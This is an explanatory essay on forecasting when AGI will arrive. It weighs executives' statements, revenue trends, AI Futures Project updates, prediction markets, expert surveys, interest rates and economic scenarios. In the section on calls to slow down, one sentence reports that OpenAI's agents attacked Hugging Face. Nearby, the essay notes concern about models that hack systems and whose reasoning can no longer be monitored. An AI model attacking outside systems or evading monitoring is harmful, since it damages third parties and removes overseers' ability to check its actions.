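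Amodei told Patel in early 2026 that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there", although he wasn't sure he would have foreseen how far ahead code would get. An error of a year or two is small in a forecast about the next decade, but it is several times longer than the three to six months he gave for AI to be writing 90% of the code. By his own estimate of his error, he shouldn't have named so short a period.

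### What executives know and what they are selling

Executives know most about models their companies have trained but not yet released. Anthropic had three such models in the autumn of 2026, and anyone who had used them could predict the next few months of public releases better than an outsider could. That advantage is smaller for longer-range predictions. Someone who uses a model six months before its release learns little from it about 2030 and nothing about how an insurer's legal department will react to it.

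Research goals differ from other predictions because executives can help to achieve them. OpenAI could assign staff and computing power to building its research intern, but Amodei had no comparable control over entry-level employment across the United States.

Executives also need money from investors, who will pay more if they expect the models to do more. Anthropic's stock market listing in November raised about $93.5 billion, including shares that existing owners sold, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Reportedly Floated Immersive Video Games*. Suppose there is a 90% chance that an executive would predict AGI within two years if the company's internal evidence supported it, and a 60% chance if the evidence didn't. A listener who initially thought the evidence was equally likely to support it or not should be only 60% confident that it does after hearing the prediction.

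AI companies sometimes have a reason to play down disruption. A company about to sell shares wants investors to believe its models will do valuable work, but doesn't want the public to fear losing their jobs. Business Insider noticed that AI executives were talking more about shared benefits and less about disruption as their companies prepared to go public, according to IT之家's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026). The softer statements of mid-2026 are therefore weak evidence that anyone's private forecast had changed. Amodei softened his statements less than most. In a June essay he wrote that large and lasting job losses were still quite likely even if governments tried to cushion them, and he proposed wage insurance and taxes on AI companies.

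Companies can also understate their progress. METR compared Anthropic's August risk report with internal data and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to ETV Bharat. Readers who lowered Anthropic's figures because they assumed the company always exaggerates would have made them less accurate.

### Calls to slow down

Some statements appear to go against the speaker's interest. In September 2026, about two months before Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". The same month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common, and that companies' voluntary safety policies should become mandatory.

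The usual reply is that warnings about AI work as advertising, because a product that needs restraining must be impressive. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, raised a version of this with Amodei in March 2025, saying a cynic would describe Anthropic's talk of its mission as marketing. Safety does seem to attract customers, and Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, reports that it was helping the company win large businesses. A leading company would also lose less from a slowdown that bound every company than from one it undertook alone.

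Executives' sacrifices are better evidence of their sincerity than their warnings. Amodei told Froman that Anthropic had delayed its first model by about six months over safety concerns, and so arguably gave up the chance to release it before ChatGPT. The delay could have been expensive, although nobody knew in 2022 how popular a chatbot would be.

OpenAI's restrictions in the summer of 2026 are easier to measure. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In August it restricted work on Astra again, and the computing power researchers used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. But they moved much of it to other models, which offset about 85% of the reduction. The restrictions delayed Astra while taking away little of OpenAI's overall research capacity.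 Pachocki also argues for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, because people can use them to build defences, so the slowdown he hopes for would constrain OpenAI less than it first appears.

Even a sincere warning may be weak evidence of whether models can do ordinary jobs. Pachocki is worried about models that can break into computer systems and whose reasoning people can no longer monitor reliably. A model could be dangerous in both ways and still be unable to run an accounts department.

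Tao Lin, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said in an interview published four days before the company's shares began trading that AI would match or exceed top experts in nearly every field by around the end of 2027, and that almost everyone would eventually become permanently unemployable. He probably means what he says, though the timing might look convenient because Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Own AI Safety Researcher Warns* notes. He also wants AI companies to slow their research to about a quarter of its present pace, which would be unlikely to raise the share price. McCrory, who also works for Anthropic, thinks people will still have to check and correct AI's work on complex tasks, though he accepts that the long-term effects are uncertain if AI learns to improve itself.

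## How forecasters turn economic evidence into AGI dates

Forecasters can look at the same revenue figures and give AGI dates that are decades apart. They disagree partly about how much weak economic value should move a forecast. Bayes's rule separates that disagreement from what each of them believed beforehand. In terms of odds, it says

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if AGI is near ÷ probability of the evidence if it isn't)

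Suppose a forecaster gives even odds that AGI will arrive within five years. If the limited economic value of today's language models is half as likely when AGI is that close as when it isn't, the odds fall from 1:1 to 1:2, a probability of one third. If it is equally likely in both cases, the forecast stays the same.

The four views of Patel's argument imply different ratios. The numbers below are illustrative, and every row starts from even odds.

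| View | Likelihood of today's weak value if AGI is within five years, compared with if it isn't | Probability of AGI within five years afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The models lack abilities most jobs need | Half | 33% |
| Adoption lags but will soon catch up | Four-fifths | 44% |
| AGI could come before the economy shows it | Nine-tenths | 47% |
| Adoption stays slow however able the models become | Equal | 50% |

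Patel thinks models close to AGI should already be replacing many workers, so he takes their limited economic value as evidence that AGI is not near. If revenue lags ability by a year or two, as Amodei guesses, it should look modest now even if AGI is near. Someone who expects firms to take decades to adopt AI learns almost nothing about AGI timing from the same figures.

The ratio determines how much a forecaster's odds change, so the final probability also depends on the starting one. With a ratio of one half, someone who starts at 10% ends at about 5%, and someone who starts at 90% ends at about 82%.

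Forecasters can also easily count the same evidence twice. Low revenue and flat productivity both follow from firms making little use of AI. If each is half as likely when AGI is near as when it isn't, treating them as independent would cut a 50% probability of near-term AGI to 20%. If the two together are 0.4 times as likely when AGI is near, the probability should fall only to 29%.

Revenue growth is also evidence. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue grew 4.5-fold in about ten months. If growth that fast is twice as likely when AGI is near, and the low level of revenue is half as likely, the two effects cancel and a forecast that started at even odds returns to even odds.

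### From $135 billion to $10 trillion

The spring 2026 essay *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* calls revenue its author's favourite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game. The simplest way to get a date from revenue is to choose a target and extend the trend. The table starts from $135 billion a year, slightly more than the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026. It ends 74 times higher, at $10 trillion, which is a third of an assumed $30 trillion wage bill for knowledge workers.

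| Annual growth | Years to reach $10 trillion | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.9 | Autumn 2028 |
| 5 times | 2.7 | Mid-2029 |
| 3 times | 3.9 | Autumn 2030 |
| 2 times | 6.2 | Early 2033 |

Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold a year, while the combined revenue of the leading companies, leaving out Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Combined growth sped up partly because Anthropic, the faster grower, became a larger share of the total. If one company has $20 billion in revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year while another has $9 billion and grows tenfold, their total grows 5.5-fold in the first year and 7.2-fold in the second, even though neither company's growth has sped up. Anthropic can't keep winning customers from OpenAI once it has most of them. It also needs more chips to keep growing. If each dollar of revenue kept requiring as much computing power as it does now, $10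 trillion in revenue would require 74 times today's computing power.

Even threefold annual growth isn't a safe assumption. In October 2026 the two companies' combined revenue was growing at a rate of 2.6-fold a year, and limited programming budgets could slow it further. Growth could also be much faster than threefold if the models gained an ability that let them take over whole jobs.

Even a correct revenue forecast wouldn't show when AGI will arrive, because low prices or slow adoption could keep revenue far below $10 trillion for years afterward.

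### Revenue as one of three anchors

The AI Futures Project, whose *AI 2027* scenario has AI research automated before the wider economy changes, uses revenue more cautiously. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts an early milestone on the way to AGI called the "Automated Coder". This is an AI so useful for programming that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give it up.

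Some forecasters relate the leading company's revenue to its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of to the date. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, roughly what the best models gain in a year. The forecasters then guess how much the company will be earning when it first has an Automated Coder, and work out when its models will reach the corresponding score. One advantage is that a slowdown in building data centres would automatically make the predicted date later.

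They expect revenue growth to slow soon, and their median for the current rate is five- to sevenfold a year. The example below applies sixfold growth to Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion at the end of October and uses two made-up thresholds.

| Revenue at which an Automated Coder arrives | Wait if revenue grows sixfold a year | Wait if it grows threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | 1.0 years | 1.7 years |
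| $3 trillion | 2.0 years | 3.3 years |

If growth stays that fast, a sixfold error in the threshold moves the date by only a year. A very rough guess at the threshold can therefore give a fairly precise date, but only if the growth rate is right. Lifland and his co-authors add that their formula ignores changes in profit margins and in how much computing power goes to customers, and that revenue may not keep rising exponentially with the index.

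Their other two anchors are METR's time horizons and "coding uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. They prefer uplift. Kokotajlo put it at 2 in August 2026, with the part above 1 doubling every five months, and thought an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of about 20. The part above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. If uplift had been only 1.2 in August 2026, near the top of the range METR measured in an earlier trial, the same calculation would give spring 2029.

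All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is only modest evidence, because the same people chose the parameters for each method and all three depend on the same forecast of how fast AI models improve. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Halstead lowered the forecasting model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, partly to allow for errors nobody had thought of.

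AI Futures Project has moved its dates both later and earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

The largest recent change came on 10 November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. The term means roughly a system that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of these forecasters, had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029.

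The forecasters made that change in response to METR's estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress had doubled and that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Revenue had little to do with it, and OpenAI's sales were flat at the time. The forecasters calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which would put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. But METR wouldn't be surprised if the total speed-up were only 1.3-fold, in which case AI alone would account for a speed-up of about 1.2-fold. The new dates therefore depend heavily on METR's estimate, and outsiders can't see the main evidence for it.

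### Expert panels and Metaculus

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. In spring 2026, the median forecast was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Half of the 80% falls by the experts' median date, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%.

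The panel's demanding definition of AGI requires the system to be on sale, so a model that a company kept for its own research wouldn't count.

On Metaculus, where anyone can make predictions, the medians were much earlier. In late July 2026, the median date for "weakly general AI" was August 2028. To qualify, a single system must pass a text-based Turing test, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from limited play.

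The median for the "first general AI system" was October 2032. To count, a system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and sound, answer exam questions in many subjects, solve programming problems and assemble a complicated model car. Neither question requires AI to do a job or earn money. The second could stay unresolved long after AI had transformed office work if robots were still too clumsy to assemble the car.

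| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures, November 2026 | AI researcher better than the best human team | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system, including robotics | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | Better than a 90th-percentile professional in all mainly non-physical occupations | 2047, if before 2100 |
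| Experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

The dates in the rows span more than 20 years, but some of that gap would remain even if everyone agreed about the technology, because the forecasts are for different milestones. A superhuman AI researcher could arrive in 2027 and the panel's AGI several years later, and both forecasts would be right. A gap of two decades is much harder to explain this way, because a superhuman researcher should be good at finding whatever the models still lack.

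The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that economists gave exceptionally rapid AI progress by 2030 a 14% chance. They gave a 61% chance to at least moderate progress, in which AI independently does tasks that now take a skilled person days, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026). The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, before most of 2026's new models were released.

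In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, all five groups, including employees of AI companies, had a median forecast of 2.5% annual growth, compared with the usual medium-run forecast of 2.0%. Even in the rapid scenario, where AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks, experts expected growth of only about 4%.

### Where economists and technologists part

Cunningham has collected forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth, and the assumptions behind them. At the low end is an IMF forecast for Europe of 0.2 percentage points a year over five years, made using Acemoglu's method and nearly the same inputs. In one scenario, Korinek and Suh assume that AI will be able to do every task within 20 years, which raises growth to about 18% a year.

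The IMF's economists kept to a five-year horizon because their framework doesn't capture longer-term transformation. Their forecast assumes no AGI, so its low number can't be evidence that AGI is distant. High forecasts need the same caution. Epoch AI's model gives 30% growth under its default settings, but its lead author, Ege Erdil, says he doesn't personally predict that for the United States in the next ten years.

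Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) notes that economists in Cunningham's collection almost all expect AI to add less than 3% a year, while people in the AI industry expect much more. Its author, who is sceptical of explosive growth, thinks argument has done little to bring the groups together. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts for the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The median superforecaster said 5% and the median expert 25%.

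The participants then read each other's reasoning and could win rewards for predicting the other group's answers. Afterwards, the superforecasters' median fell to 2.5%, while the experts' median didn't change. In a follow-up, 22 people with opposing views each spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarise the other side's arguments to its satisfaction, but their views didn't converge either.

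According to Asterisk, people reasonably stay close to their initial estimates because the arguments are weak evidence. Raising someone's probability of explosive growth from 2.5% to 25% would take evidence 13 times as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. Economic models rarely provide evidence that strong. In a model by Jones and Tonetti, growth passes 20% and keeps accelerating under some assumptions but continues as usual under others, so a reader who doubts the first set of assumptions can choose the second.

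This explains why debate changes few minds, but better evidence might still change them. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) attributes the spread of growth forecasts to three assumptions that people can already test. For example, a forecaster who assumes that firms will use AI for 23% of exposed tasks will have to revise the forecast if firms use it for half.

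### What interest rates say about investors' beliefs

Moll and Imas quote Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who advises people to factor economic doublings into their expectations for the 2030s. In 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish looked at long-term real interest rates, which are adjusted for inflation, to see whether investors had priced in such growth.

If people expect to be several times richer in ten years, they have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. Lenders can then charge more. The same holds if people expect AI to kill everyone, because savings would be worthless. A standard formula for the first case is

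*r* = ρ + θ*g*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people prefer spending now to spending later, *g* is the expected growth of their consumption, and θ is how quickly extra money loses value to them as they get richer. If ρ is 1% and θ is 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%.

Now suppose investors expect growth of 2% for five years, followed by five years at 15% if AGI arrives.

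| Probability investors give to AGI in five years | Ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 5.7% |
| 100% | 9.5% |

Chow and his co-authors concluded that investors weren't expecting AI to transform the world soon, because long-term real interest rates in the United States were below 2% at the time. They also found that countries where people expected faster growth tended to have higher real rates. Anyone sure that investors were wrong could borrow cheaply at a fixed rate or bet against long-term bonds.

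The table suggests that low interest rates are hard to reconcile with investors being confident of explosive growth. But a 10% chance of such growth adds only half a percentage point to rates, which changes in government borrowing could easily hide. A rise in rates would also be ambiguous, because borrowing to build data centres can push them up whether or not AGI is near.

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tested the idea in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) by studying bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields, including those on inflation-protected bonds, fell and stayed lower for weeks. Taken at face value, this suggests that investors responded by expecting slower growth or by giving less weight to extreme outcomes, good or bad. But there were few releases to study, and other news was moving bond prices at the same time.

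Another objection is that the formula treats everyone as sharing in the growth. Office workers who expect AI to cut their pay might save more, which would push interest rates down even as total output rose.

Economists also disagree about how far interest rates would rise. In slides on monetary policy under AGI, Korinek ties the neutral real interest rate to the growth rate of a fast-growing machine economy. In the extreme scenario he later built with colleagues, growth reaches 15.4% but the return on capital rises only from 6.5% to 8.3%. They explain that their model doesn't yet link the return to growth, and that adding this link could raise the return substantially.

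Interest rates at best reflect what investors believe. Many investors have presumably noticed how little AI has done for productivity, so their doubts about near-term AGI aren't independent confirmation that it is distant.

### Three scenarios to 2030

In September 2026, Korinek and colleagues published three scenarios for the American economy. They write that these "are not predictions, and we attach no probabilities to them". Each scenario describes what would follow if AI reached a certain level of ability and use by 2030.

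| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those for which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
| GDP growth over the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
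| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the modest scenario, people do 4% of tasks with AI and get about 30% more from each, measured in logarithms. Multiplying these two figures by labour's 60% share of income gives a 0.7% rise in total factor productivity. Firms also add equipment, which brings the GDP gain to 1.6%.

All three scenarios start from the same estimate for mid-2026, when AI could affect 14% of tasks and people used it for a tenth of those. The scenarios barely differ before the end of 2027, so the small effects seen so far are about equally likely in each. By Bayes's rule, those effects shouldn't change anyone's view of which scenario is coming. Korinek and his co-authors make the same point about jobs, where muted effects could mean either that AI's effects will stay modest or that a more extreme change has only just begun.

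A survey of 10,980 American adults compared the scenarios with public opinion. The median answers came close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher in 2030. But about 30% of respondents thought AI would save no time even on tasks that suited it, while 49% thought it would cut the time at least in half.

The extreme scenario falls short of AGI, since AI does only about half of today's cognitive work and the model leaves out rapid progress in robotics. The model also leaves out some ways AI research could speed up automation, so by 2030 AI has added only 0.6% to the stock of ideas. Korinek and his co-authors call their estimates of AI's effect on innovation "likely a lower bound". The AI Futures Project expects change to come mainly through research, so its forecasters would have good reason to think even this scenario is too mild.

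Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two will show how quickly AI's capabilities increase, how quickly the technology spreads and how much productivity it adds where firms use it. A recession or another shock could hide the early signs of AI's effect on GDP, so forecasters may be able to distinguish the scenarios sooner from the share of tasks that people do with AI than from growth.
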